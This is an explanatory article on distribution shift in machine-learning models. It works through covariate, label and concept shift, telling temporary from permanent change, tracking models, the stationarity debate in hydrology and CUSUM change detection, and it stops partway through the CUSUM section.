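# Machine-learning models after a permanent change in their data

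## What a training baseline is and how a change in the data breaks it

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into predictions, using parameters, which are numbers fitted to past data. A bank's model turns facts about an applicant into a probability of default, and a hospital's model turns vital signs into a risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The builders also derive other values from the same data, such as a threshold for alarms, an estimate of the typical error and a test score. The parameters and these other values make up the training baseline, which is everything a system takes from past data as its standard of what is normal.

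A distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Some shifts are temporary, but others last at least as long as the model's decisions matter, and inputs that were once rare become typical. How much of the baseline remains valid depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Fitting to the past and testing on it

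To fit a model, its builders collect n past cases, each with an input x and a known outcome y. They choose a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each error, and a computer then searches for the function f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Suppose the loss is squared error, and y is 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid. For a group of applicants with identical recorded inputs, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the group's mean outcome, which is its past default rate. If 2 in 100 defaulted, the fitted prediction is 2%. The calculation uses no information about why they defaulted or whether the reason will last.

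A flexible model can memorize its training cases, so builders usually fit it on some of the available cases and compute its average loss on the rest, the test set. That average estimates the expected loss under P, the distribution behind the old data. In use, the model's expected loss is the one under Q, the distribution of later cases, and the two losses are guaranteed to be equal only if Q = P. A larger test set reduces the estimate's sampling error but not any error caused by a difference between P and Q.

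Statisticians have three standard ways of stating that the future resembles the past:

- Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another, as with repeated throws of one die.
- A process is stationary when its statistical properties do not depend on the date, even if neighbouring values are related. In a stable climate a warm day tends to follow a warm day, but (once the seasons are removed) that tendency and the average temperature are the same in one decade as in the next.
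- Observations are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, as with cards dealt from a shuffled deck: an ace makes the next ace less likely, yet no position in the deck favours aces.

Builders usually hold back test cases by splitting their data at random. This makes the training and test cases exchangeable, even if the process changed while the data were being collected. Next year's cases were not part of the split, so a model with a good held-out score could have almost any level of performance on them.

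Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured the gap by training networks to predict the sitter's sex from 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each network on portraits up to a cutoff year, then tested it on held-out portraits from the training period and on portraits from later years. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, reached about 93% accuracy on the held-out portraits and about 79% on later ones. A plain network without that structure started near 69% and lost only about 7 points. The 79% is an average over all later periods, some of them many decades after the cutoff, so the drop from 93% overstates what a model would lose in its first year or two. The loss also varies with the task. When the researchers trained models to sort scientific abstracts into seven subjects, most lost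 only about 3 points on a ranking score where 100 is perfect.

### The parts of a training baseline

A shift can damage one part of a baseline without damaging the others, and each part fails differently. The figures in this list are illustrative, and the two on thresholds and errors assume a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

- Fitted parameters hold the relation between input and outcome as it stood in the old data. In *Distributional shift*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues describe past data as frozen into them. If the relation changes, the model goes on issuing the old answer, often with unchanged confidence.
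- Scaling statistics are the means and standard deviations that put inputs on a common scale. With a mean income of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000, an income of 60,000 enters the model as +2, a rare high value. If all incomes rise by half, 60,000 is the new average, and the most ordinary applicant enters as +2.
- Alarm thresholds usually sit at a percentile of past scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile gives alarms on 1% of normal cases. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the same threshold gives alarms on about 9%. If every score falls by as much, the alarms nearly stop, and real faults can pass beneath the threshold.
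- Error estimates come from the spread of past errors. An interval wide enough for 90% of the old errors takes in only about 59% of the new ones if their standard deviation doubles.
- Reference samples are stored past cases with which a monitor compares new ones. After a lasting shift every new batch differs from the store, so the monitor reports the same change again and again, and a second change is hard to see behind the first.
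- Test scores are averages over the old mix of cases. They can go out of date even while every single prediction remains right.

### Three kinds of shift from two forms of one distribution

Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with outcome y. The definition of conditional probability allows two equivalent ways of writing it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first form, P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the input, which a predictive model estimates. In the second, P(y) is the frequency of each outcome, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the outcome. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the first form suits problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and the second suits problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease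 causes symptoms.

The kinds of shift follow from changing one factor and keeping the other. If Q again stands for the new distribution, the table of shifts in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) amounts to this:

- Covariate shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes Q(x) P(y|x). The inputs, also called covariates, change in frequency, and each input still calls for the same prediction.
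- Label shift: P(y) P(x|y) becomes Q(y) P(x|y). The outcomes change in frequency, and the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same.
- Concept shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes P(x) Q(y|x). The same input now calls for a different answer.

In the remaining combination, P(y) stays the same and P(x|y) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of new imaging equipment that makes the same disease look different in scans. P(y|x) normally also changes, so this is a concept shift as the term is used here.

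Researchers have never settled on a common vocabulary. Quiñonero-Candela and his co-editors collected work on the problem in *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed common terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). In 2023, González and colleagues still listed "target shift", "prior probability shift" and "global drift" among the names in use for label shift. The threefold division has lasted better than the names, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots.

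### One loan book under each kind of shift

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of applicants. Group A defaults at 2% and group B at 10%, and 80% of applicants belong to A. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. A well-fitted model predicts 2% for anyone in A and 10% for anyone in B. The table compares this starting point with the results of three separate changes.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
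|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in A and B | 80% and 20% | 40% and 60% | 78.7% and 21.3% | 80% and 20% |
| Correct prediction for A | 2% | 2% | 4.1% | 6% |
| Correct prediction for B | 10% | 10% | 18.8% | 10% |
| Overall default rate | 3.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Share of defaulters from A | 44% | 12% | 44% | 71% |

Under covariate shift, the applicants change to a 40/60 mix and the overall rate rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. The predictions for both groups stay correct, but every figure the bank averaged over the old mix is now wrong, including the money it set aside for losses. The model's average squared error also rises, from 0.034 to 0.062, because individual outcomes are harder to predict at a 10% risk than at a 2% risk.

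The bank can calculate the new averages from its old records by weighting each record by Q(x)/P(x), which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B. The weighted default rate is 6.8%, which the bank can calculate before any new loan defaults. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, describes this method, importance weighting, as the standard approach to covariate shift.

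The two predictions may not both be right to begin with. González and colleagues note that a model may have learned poorly in a region where the training data were thin, and that the weakness shows when more cases fall in that region. If the bank had 1,000 old records, only 200 came from B, with about 20 defaults among them. The 10% estimate then has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and it now applies to three-fifths of applicants instead of one-fifth.

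Suppose label shift doubles the overall default rate to 7.2%, while defaulters as a class and repayers as a class look exactly as before. Then 44.4% of defaulters (1.6 of every 3.6 in the old data) and 81.3% of repayers (78.4 of every 96.4) still come from group A. Out of 1,000 new applicants, 72 will default and 928 will repay. Group A will contain 32 of the defaulters and about 755 of the repayers, so its correct prediction is 32/787, or 4.1%. Group B will contain the other 40 defaulters and about 173 repayers, so its correct prediction is 40/213, or 18.8%. Both of the model's predictions are now about half the correct values.

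So label shift does change P(y|x), even though the typical defaulter has not changed. The exception is a problem in which each input belongs to one class with certainty. Because P(y|x) changes, predicted probabilities that match the outcomes in one sample cannot in general match them in another with different class frequencies, as González and colleagues note. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a cough in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic a much larger share of the people who cough have it, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

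Lipton and colleagues also show how to estimate the new outcome frequencies without observing any new outcomes, provided the shift is a label shift. Suppose the bank flags every applicant in B. In the old data, it flagged 55.6% of defaulters and 18.7% of repayers. If it now flags 21.3% of applicants, the default rate q must satisfy 0.556q + 0.187(1 − q) = 0.213, so q is about 7%. Doubling the default rate raises the share of applicants in B by 1.3 percentage points.

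This estimate depends on assuming label shift, however. If the bank instead assumes that the same small change is covariate shift, it keeps the default rates of 2% and 10% and gets an overall rate of 3.7%. The unlabelled applications are consistent with both assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Sometimes the inputs do rule one of them out. A mix with 60% in B cannot come from label shift here, since even a population made up entirely of defaulters would have only 55.6% in B. In less extreme cases, the bank needs knowledge from outside the data about what caused the change.

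In concept shift, the applicants stay the same but their chance of defaulting changes. If group A's default rate rises from 2% to 6% and the mix stays at 80/20, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%. A monitor that checks only applications can't detect this change. Reweighting the old records by group can't reveal it either, because the default rate among A's old loans is 2% whatever weight A receives. The bank has to wait for new loans to default, which can take months or years.

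The overall default rate of 6.8% is the same as under the covariate shift, so a bank that watches only that figure cannot tell whether its model is still right for everyone or wrong for four applicants in five. The last row of the table distinguishes the two cases, but a bank can use it only once it has the new outcomes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause of concept shift in lending. In medicine, the definition of the outcome can also change. Butler and colleagues cite the revised definition of sepsis, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of failing organs and so changed which patients counted as cases.

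Once new outcomes exist, a simple identity divides the damage. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation and Z₁(x) its expected loss under the new one, with E₀ and E₁ for averages over old and new cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the change in average loss as

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first bracket is the part due to new inputs, and the second term is the part due to new outcomes. In the loan book, the covariate shift adds 0.028 to the average squared error, all of it in the first bracket. The concept shift adds 0.031, all of it in the second term. The two rises are nearly equal, but the covariate shift requires no change to any prediction, while the concept shift means that the bank is pricing most of its loans as if they carried a third of their actual risk. The size of the second rise is also misleading,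 because most of it comes from the greater uncertainty of a 6% risk. Correcting A's prediction to 6% would lower the average squared error by only about 0.001.

### What the records leave out

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on which variables the bank records. Suppose group A consists of employed people, who default at 1%, and unemployed people, who default at 11%, and the bank does not record employment. If 10% of the group is unemployed, its default rate is 2%. If a recession raises that share to 50%, the default rate rises to 6%, although neither kind of borrower has become riskier. In the bank's records, this is the concept shift shown in the table. If the bank recorded employment, it would be a covariate shift, and importance weighting would correct for it.

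Butler and colleagues make a related point with an invented example. A sepsis model performs well at the hospital where it was developed but badly at a second hospital, where the inputs have a visibly different distribution. The difference arises from measurement, since the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. Importance weighting therefore barely helps, even though the input statistics look like covariate shift. The remedy is to calibrate the instruments.

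Some inputs have no old relation to compare with the new one. If applicants arrive from a group C to which the bank has never lent, the bank's records cannot show whether C's default rate has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this as a flaw in the usual definition of concept shift, under which the shift is ill-defined wherever old and new inputs do not overlap. It proposes a modified definition with estimators that work on finite samples. Inputs like these are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD). Reweighting cannot handle them, because an importance weight for C would require dividing by P(x) = 0.

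### Change over time, change of place, and mixtures

Much of the evidence on distribution shift comes from moving a model to another place or population. The algebra is the same for a change over time, but then the old population is gone, and the outcomes needed to correct the model may not have happened yet. California and Puerto Rico, by contrast, exist at the same time, so a researcher can collect outcomes in both, and a California model that fails in Puerto Rico is still right for California.

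The mix of shifts in P(x) and P(y|x) may also differ from one case to another. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted models to census, taxi and road-accident records from one place or period, applied them to another, and divided the lost accuracy into a part due to changes in P(x) and a part due to changes in P(y|x). P(y|x) accounted for the larger part in most of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points (the paper gives 80% of pairs in one passage and 87% in another). An income model moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points, 89% of it from P(y|x). A model of public health coverage moved from 2010 to 2017 lost 6.4 points, only 13% of it from P(y|x).

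Only one of the seven settings involved time, which is too few to conclude that time mostly changes the inputs. There is firmer evidence that changes in P(y|x) are common. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the work revised in August 2025, found this again across 8 data sets and 172 pairs. It also found that algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. All of these results concern tables of recorded facts. Liu and colleagues suspect that P(y|x) changes in such tables because variables are missing, as with the unrecorded jobs in group A. They expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the input contains most of what the answer depends on.

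In practice, the three kinds of shift seldom occur alone. Butler and colleagues call joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare, and Holzinger and Colletti say much the same of data that change over time. A recession, for example, changes both who applies for loans and how often each kind of borrower defaults. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses one mathematically tractable combination, a label shift followed by a covariate shift or the reverse.

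Practitioners tend to separate mixed causes one at a time, in a set order. For a credit model that has become worse at separating good payers from bad, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* first checks whether a change in the composition of the portfolio explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself, in line with concept shift. This last attribution is only as reliable as the earlier checks. The remainder also includes the effect of any change in a variable that nobody recorded, so the bank may rebuild the model when it needed to add that variable to its data.

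## Temporary and permanent change, and why they look alike at first

Covariate, label and concept shift differ in which part of the distribution changes. A model's owner also needs to know how long the change will last, but the first unusual figures look the same whether it is temporary or permanent. A bank that rebuilds its model around a brief disturbance has to undo the work when the disturbance ends. If it keeps its old model after a lasting shift, it misprices its loans until it rebuilds.

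### Shapes of change over time

A time series is a sequence of readings of one quantity in date order, such as a river's daily flow. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) classifies disturbances by their effect on later readings. Let ω be the effect on the first disturbed reading and k the number of readings since then. The first three shapes below come from that paper, and the other two are added to complete the set.

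- Outlier: the effect is ω at the first reading and zero afterwards, as when a clerk types 400 for 40. Chen and Liu call this an additive outlier.
- Temporary change: the effect is ωδᵏ, with δ between 0 and 1, so it fades. At δ = 0.7, the value Chen and Liu recommend, about half of it remains after two readings and 3% after ten.
- Level shift: the effect is ω at every later reading.
- Gradual trend: the effect grows by a fixed amount β per reading, so it is βk.
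- Recurring regime: the process returns to a state it has been in before, at fixed dates in a seasonal cycle or at irregular ones in economic booms and slumps.

Chen and Liu's three shapes all follow the formula ωδᵏ, where k is the number of readings since the first affected one. The effect is an outlier when δ = 0, a temporary change when δ is between 0 and 1, and a level shift when δ = 1. At the first affected reading, k is 0 and the effect is ω for any δ, so only later readings give information about δ.

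Some temporary changes stop abruptly. *Detecting Outliers*, a page in SAS's statistical software manual, defines a temporary level shift as one that has its full effect for a fixed period and then no effect. A road closure fits this pattern better than one of gradual fading.

Economists call a lasting change in level or slope a structural break. Perron (1989) allowed each economic series one such break in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* describes a break in slope, where national output fluctuates around a trend line that is steeper in one part of the record than in the other.

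Chen and Liu also define an innovational outlier, a shock to the process itself that affects later readings in the same way as any ordinary fluctuation. In a stationary series its effect dies out exponentially, but in some non-stationary series the same shock produces a permanent level shift. How long a disturbance lasts can therefore depend on the process as much as on the event. After a week-long strike, one firm may recover fully while another permanently loses some of its customers.

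### Permanence relative to a decision horizon

No finite record can prove that a change is permanent. Suppose a level rose 100 readings ago and has stayed up. It may stay up for ever, or it may fall back at the next reading. Both possibilities give the 100 readings the same probability, so no test on those readings can favour either. A longer record has the same limit, because the level could still fall back after the record ends.

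A usable definition has to refer to the decisions that depend on the model. A shift is permanent for a decision if it does not reverse within the period over which the decision has effects, known as the decision horizon. An electricity company can apply this to three kinds of change:

- A seasonal cycle. In January, cold weather is permanent for the engineer who schedules tomorrow's power stations. For the manager who buys fuel for the whole year, it is one part of a stable pattern.
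- A ten-year regime. A smelter opens and will run for ten years. Its demand is permanent for a one-year fuel contract and temporary for a power station with a working life of 40 years. In the ninth year it is temporary even for a three-year contract, so the horizon has to start from the date of the decision.
- A slow trend. Demand grows by 0.5% a year. The growth never reverses, so by duration alone it is permanent for everyone. Tomorrow's schedule can ignore it, while over 40 years it adds up to 22%.

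The trend shows that a lasting change can still be too small to matter for a decision. A change matters if it lasts through the decision's horizon and, within that horizon, is larger than the error the decision can tolerate.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, give an example where the right forecast depends on the horizon. They generated 1,000 values from one stationary process with long swings and treated the first 150 as the past. Those 150 values seem to contain two breaks, a large rise at the 70th and a smaller drop at the 120th, and common practice would be to fit a separate model to each of the three stretches. For a short horizon, they instead use the current local average with a reduced variance, and for a long one, the overall average with the full variance. They can do this because they know the process. A forecaster with only the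 150 past values would have to estimate the overall average from the three stretches.

The abnormal period may also be the one that supplied the training data. In *dashi*, a paper presenting a software library for finding shifts in data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) simulated four years of records on gestational diabetes (diabetes that develops in pregnancy). Inconsistent coding corrupted the diagnoses in the first two years, lessened in the third and was gone by the fourth. Models trained on the early records failed badly on the later ones. Although the coding fault was temporary, the return to good coding was a lasting shift from the data those models had been trained on.

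### How many readings separate an outlier from a level shift

Chen and Liu prove that if a disturbance begins at the last reading of a series, it is impossible to tell from the series which of their four types it is. For every type, the estimated size of the disturbance is the gap between that reading and its forecast.

Later readings separate the explanations at a rate that is easy to calculate. Suppose that readings are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a level shift would raise the mean to d. By Bayes' rule, each further reading x multiplies the odds of a shift against an outlier by the ratio of its probability densities under the two explanations. The natural logarithm of that ratio is

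dx − d²/2

The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the shift is real, x averages d, so each reading adds d²/2 nats on average.

Suppose 99 out of 100 such first deviations in the past were outliers. The prior odds are then 99 to 1 in favor of an outlier, and making them even takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. A shift of two standard deviations adds 2 nats per reading, so this takes two to three further readings. A shift of half a standard deviation adds only 0.125 nats per reading, so it takes about 37. With daily data, the owner needs a few days in the first case and more than five weeks in the second.

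These are averages, and single cases vary widely. The evidence from one reading has a standard deviation of d nats. After three readings from a real shift of two standard deviations, the odds still favour an outlier in about one case in three.

Other explanations for the first deviation are harder to rule out. The table gives the number of further readings needed for the average evidence to bring odds of 99 to 1 against a level shift down to even. The last two rows are for series in which each reading depends on earlier readings only through the one just before it.

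| Competing explanation | Shift of 2 standard deviations | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier, independent readings | 3 | 37 |
| Temporary change that fades by 30% per reading | 6 | 41 |
| Innovational outlier, correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings | 7 | 111 |
| Innovational outlier, correlation of 0.9 | 44 | 699 |

The first few readings after a fading change resemble those after a level shift, so they add little evidence about which has occurred. Correlation between readings weakens the evidence more. In a strongly correlated series, one high reading tends to follow another even when the underlying level has not moved, so a long run of high readings is only weak evidence that it has.

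The calculation also takes the size of the shift and the usual spread as known. In practice the owner estimates both, and the deviating readings inflate the estimated spread, which makes the deviation look smaller than it is. Among other remedies, Chen and Liu consider basing the spread on the median deviation, which a few extreme readings barely affect.

The table does not cover a temporary change of unknown length that keeps its full size while it lasts. Until such a change ends, its readings have the same distribution as those of a permanent shift, so the only evidence for permanence is how long the change has lasted. Let S(m) be the probability that a temporary change lasts longer than m readings. If the change outlasts m readings, the odds in favour of permanence grow by a factor of 1/S(m). For example, if a tenth of the surviving temporary changes end at each reading, S(10) is about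 0.35, and the odds have not quite tripled after ten readings. The owner needs data on similar past changes to estimate S, and there are none for an unprecedented event.

In a separate paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) examined disturbances close to the date when a forecast starts. Such a disturbance can carry over into the forecast, and misjudging its type adds to the error. They recommend a lower threshold for detecting disturbances near the end of a series. They also concede that statistical procedures may be unable to determine the type of disturbance there, which they say justifies combining forecasts with human judgement.

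### A tracking model and the speed at which it learns

Instead of deciding between outlier and shift, a forecaster can adjust the estimated level a little after every reading. The standard model for this is the local-level model, which treats each reading as a hidden level plus noise and lets the level move by a random amount between readings:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Here y is the reading, μ the level, ε the noise and η the change in level. Let q be the variance of η divided by the variance of ε. The best estimate m of the level follows the rule

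mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + K(yₜ − mₜ₋₁)

The gain K is the share of each surprise that the estimate absorbs. Its steady value follows from a short argument, with all variances in units of the noise variance. Let P be the variance of the estimate's error just before a reading. The best weight for the reading is K = P/(P + 1), and after the reading the error variance is P(1 − K), which also equals K. The level then moves and adds q, so that P = K + q before the next reading. Substituting this into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and hence

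K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

When q = 1, K is 0.62, and three readings after a step in the level, the estimate has moved 94% of the way to the new level. When q = 0.01, K is 0.095, and the estimate has moved only 63% of the way after ten readings.

Forecasters normally estimate q from the series. If the level hardly moved in the past, the estimate of q is small, and the model learns slowly after a real break. For small q the gain is close to √q, so making q a hundred times smaller makes learning ten times slower. At q = 0.0001, the estimate of the level takes 69 readings to absorb half of a step. A long, well-behaved record is good evidence for a small q, but it contains no break from which to learn how large one might be.

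A permanently high gain makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. When the level is constant, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.67 times that of the noise at a gain of K = 0.62, and 0.22 times at K = 0.095. At K = 0.62, an outlier of ten noise standard deviations shifts the estimate by more than six.

The local-level model also adjusts its estimate by the same fraction of every forecast error, however large, because it assumes that the level makes many small moves. Suppose the level instead jumps by two standard deviations once in 200 readings and is otherwise still. The average squared change is then 4/200 = 0.02 per reading. A local-level model with q = 0.02 has a gain of 0.13, which is too high while the level is still and too low when it jumps.

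Perron's work on economic series shows that a few large permanent changes can similarly be mistaken for many small ones. A series has a unit root when every shock has some permanent effect on it, as the random changes in level do in the local-level model. Without a unit root, shocks fade and the series returns to its trend. Perron showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, the standard tests cannot reject the unit root, however long the record. After allowing for a change in level at the 1929 crash and a change in slope after the 1973 oil price shock, he rejected the unit root for most of the series he examined. He concluded that the crash and the oil price shock were the only two persistent shocks in these data. This conclusion depends on the two dates, which he chose in hindsight.

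Forecasters have looked for methods that don't need a value of q in advance. In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate the current level without knowing how much it has been moving. Averaging over a longer window of recent readings reduces noise but includes more outdated readings, so the best window depends on the unknown movement. They prove that an existing noise-removal method, which doesn't need to know the movement, comes within a certain factor of the best window's error bound. The factor grows slowly with the length of the record, but it exceeds 100 for 1,000 readings and 95% confidence, so the theorem is more informative about how errors shrink than about their size. Even a forecaster who knows the date of a break has only the m readings since then to average. If the noise has standard deviation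 σ, that average has a standard error of σ/√m, which is still σ/2 after four readings.

### The pandemic in the records of an emergency service

The COVID-19 pandemic is a hard case because its effects began abruptly, had no recent precedent and lasted for different lengths of time. Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined 2,574,230 emergency calls from the Valencian region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. They converted the dispatchers' free-text notes into numbers and trained models to predict from them whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. The records contain both a lasting shift and a temporary one.

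The lasting shift came at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its system for storing information. Models trained only on the earliest records did worst on the rest of the timeline. Anyone who knew about the new system could have expected from the first day that the shift would last, because organisations rarely go back to a record system they have replaced. An analyst with only the call notes would have had to wait to see whether it lasted.

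The temporary effect appeared in 2020, when every model did unusually well on that year's calls, whichever years it had been trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the lockdown, which sharply reduced the number of injuries and routine emergencies. The remaining calls were more alike and easier to classify. In yearly data, nobody could tell that 2020 was an exception until the results for 2021 came in. An owner who took the 2020 score as the new standard would then have seen an apparent decline, although the model had not become worse. A monitor that checks only for falling performance would have missed the 2020 rise.

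Knowing the cause helped less here than in 2014. People expected the lockdown to end but did not know when. The Spanish government declared a 15-day state of alarm on 14 March 2020, then extended it six times, until 21 June. A model owner who relied on the first announced date would have been wrong by about three months. Even after the restrictions ended, it was unclear which habits would return.

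Some changes in these records remain unexplained years later. The wording of the notes changed noticeably in March 2020, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues say they have not yet found the source, although the change coincided with the lockdown. They also report a continuous drift over the years, with a prominent shift in July 2021. This makes "the old path" hard to define, since the notes would have been different in 2022 even without a pandemic.

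### Different remedies for brief and lasting shifts

Fernández-Narro and colleagues also give recommendations for medical models, and these depend on how a shift develops over time:

- For an abrupt shift in historical data, they recommend splitting the records at the event, then training separate models or giving priority to the later data. If the disturbance was brief, the builder can treat the affected batches as outliers and discard them.
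- For a gradual shift, they recommend giving more weight to recent data, retraining on a schedule and setting alarms that respond to a trend.
- For a seasonal pattern, they recommend sampling all seasons evenly, adding the date as an input where this makes clinical sense, or using a separate model for each season.

The distinction between brief and lasting abrupt shifts applies to model development, when the builder can see what happened after the event. For a model already in use, the advice for both kinds is to review the model urgently, recalibrate its thresholds or retrain it if new data are available, and if necessary suspend its automated use until it is safe again. This fits the calculation above, because nobody can tell in the first days which kind of shift has occurred. A suspension is also easy to reverse. Discarding the new data as outliers is riskier, because after a lasting shift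 they are the only data from the new conditions.

The three case studies in *dashi* show how to find shifts and measure their effect on performance. They are weaker evidence for the remedies, which the paper offers as recommendations.

### The argument over stationarity in water management

Unlike the pandemic, a gradual change may be too small to detect in the record and still matter over a long horizon. Water engineers have argued about how to plan for such changes, because their structures last for decades and they have traditionally estimated the probability of floods and droughts from past river flows. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change has made this method unsafe and that planners should give up stationarity as the default assumption. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure,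 according to a summary of the article.

Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature, because almost every time series has a stationary component. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, went further and called stationarity immortal. They use the strict definition, under which a process is non-stationary only if its statistical properties are a deterministic function of time. If a mean varies at random around a fixed value, the process is still stationary but has a larger variance. On this view, an engineer who cannot predict a change should treat it as part of the randomness.

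They also object, on practical grounds, that a non-stationary model needs extra parameters, each of which adds uncertainty to the estimates. If the model describes the change correctly, the reduction in bias may outweigh the added uncertainty, but if it depends on unreliable climate projections, both bias and variance can get worse. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari add that a false claim to know the course of a change leads engineers to underestimate the risk. They accept non-stationary models where the cause is known and measurable, as when a city spreads across a river basin. For a past change that will last, such as a new dam, they recommend adjusting the older flow data to what the river would have carried with the dam in place.

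Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, agree with much of this. They accept that a useful model combines a deterministic part with a stationary random part, that a stationary process with a long memory can look like a changing one, and that the effect of climate change would be hard to identify from river records alone. They argue from physics, which gives a reason to expect a growing change whether or not a test can detect it yet. Over the decades for which engineers design, failing to recognize a real trend may be the more serious mistake.

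A simple calculation shows how a permanent change can go undetected. Suppose a river's yearly flood peaks are independent and normally distributed, and their mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a year. With a 50-year record, a standard trend test at the 5% level has about one chance in six of detecting the rise. An engineer who finds no trend may use the record's average to design a wall that a flood would have a 1% chance of topping in any year. Fifty years later, the yearly chance is nearly 6%.

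Part of the dispute is about what counts as non-stationary. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend stationary models with larger uncertainty when no credible prediction exists. Milly and colleagues point out that if the uncertainty is larger for the future than it was for the past, the distribution has changed over time, which is non-stationarity by their definition. The choice of model still matters, because a wider range around the old mean treats a fall in flood peaks and a rise as equally likely, which wastes information if there are physical reasons to expect one over the other.

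Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would accept climate projections of river flow if they were reliable, so the remaining disagreement is about how reliable the projections have to be before engineers use them. Milly and colleagues conceded in 2015 that the models were still uncertain and insufficiently tested for this purpose, and that nobody had found a suitable replacement for stationarity. They proposed combining the projections with theory, river data and expert opinion, and including the projections' errors in the estimate. On either view, the recent average is a reasonable guide for next season's reservoir releases. But an engineer who ignores the projections when designing a dam to stand for most of a century is in effect assuming no trend, and a 50-year record is too short to justify that assumption.

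## Detecting a change in a stream of data

The owner of a model in use may receive thousands of cases a day and can test them for a change in distribution as they arrive, which is called change detection. Because nobody knows in advance when a change will come, the owner has to repeat the test with every new observation, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but increases the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

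### The CUSUM rule

The earliest method, from Walter Shewhart, compares only the latest observation with a threshold. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations instead, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the theory, credits this step with a significant gain in performance. Let f₀ be the probability density of the observations before the change and f₁ the density after it. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the rule

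Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ))

The alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading x is the evidence, in nats, that the reading gives for a change. For normal readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that may rise from 0 to d, it equals dx − d²/2, the same quantity used to tell a level shift from an outlier.

With d = 1, each reading x adds x − 0.5 to the sum. The readings 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 0.2 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.5, 1.2 and 2.8. The average amount added is −0.5 before the change, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and +0.5 afterwards, so the sum climbs.

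Without the floor at zero, 1,000 normal readings would lower the sum to about −500, and it would take another 1,000 shifted readings to bring it back to zero. The floor also removes the need to know when the change began, because Sₜ is always the largest total of evidence over all possible start dates.

### False alarms against delay

After the change, each observation adds D nats on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the old one. For a shift of d standard deviations, D = d²/2. If the owner sets h = ln γ, at least γ observations pass on average between false alarms, and the delay is about

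ln γ / D

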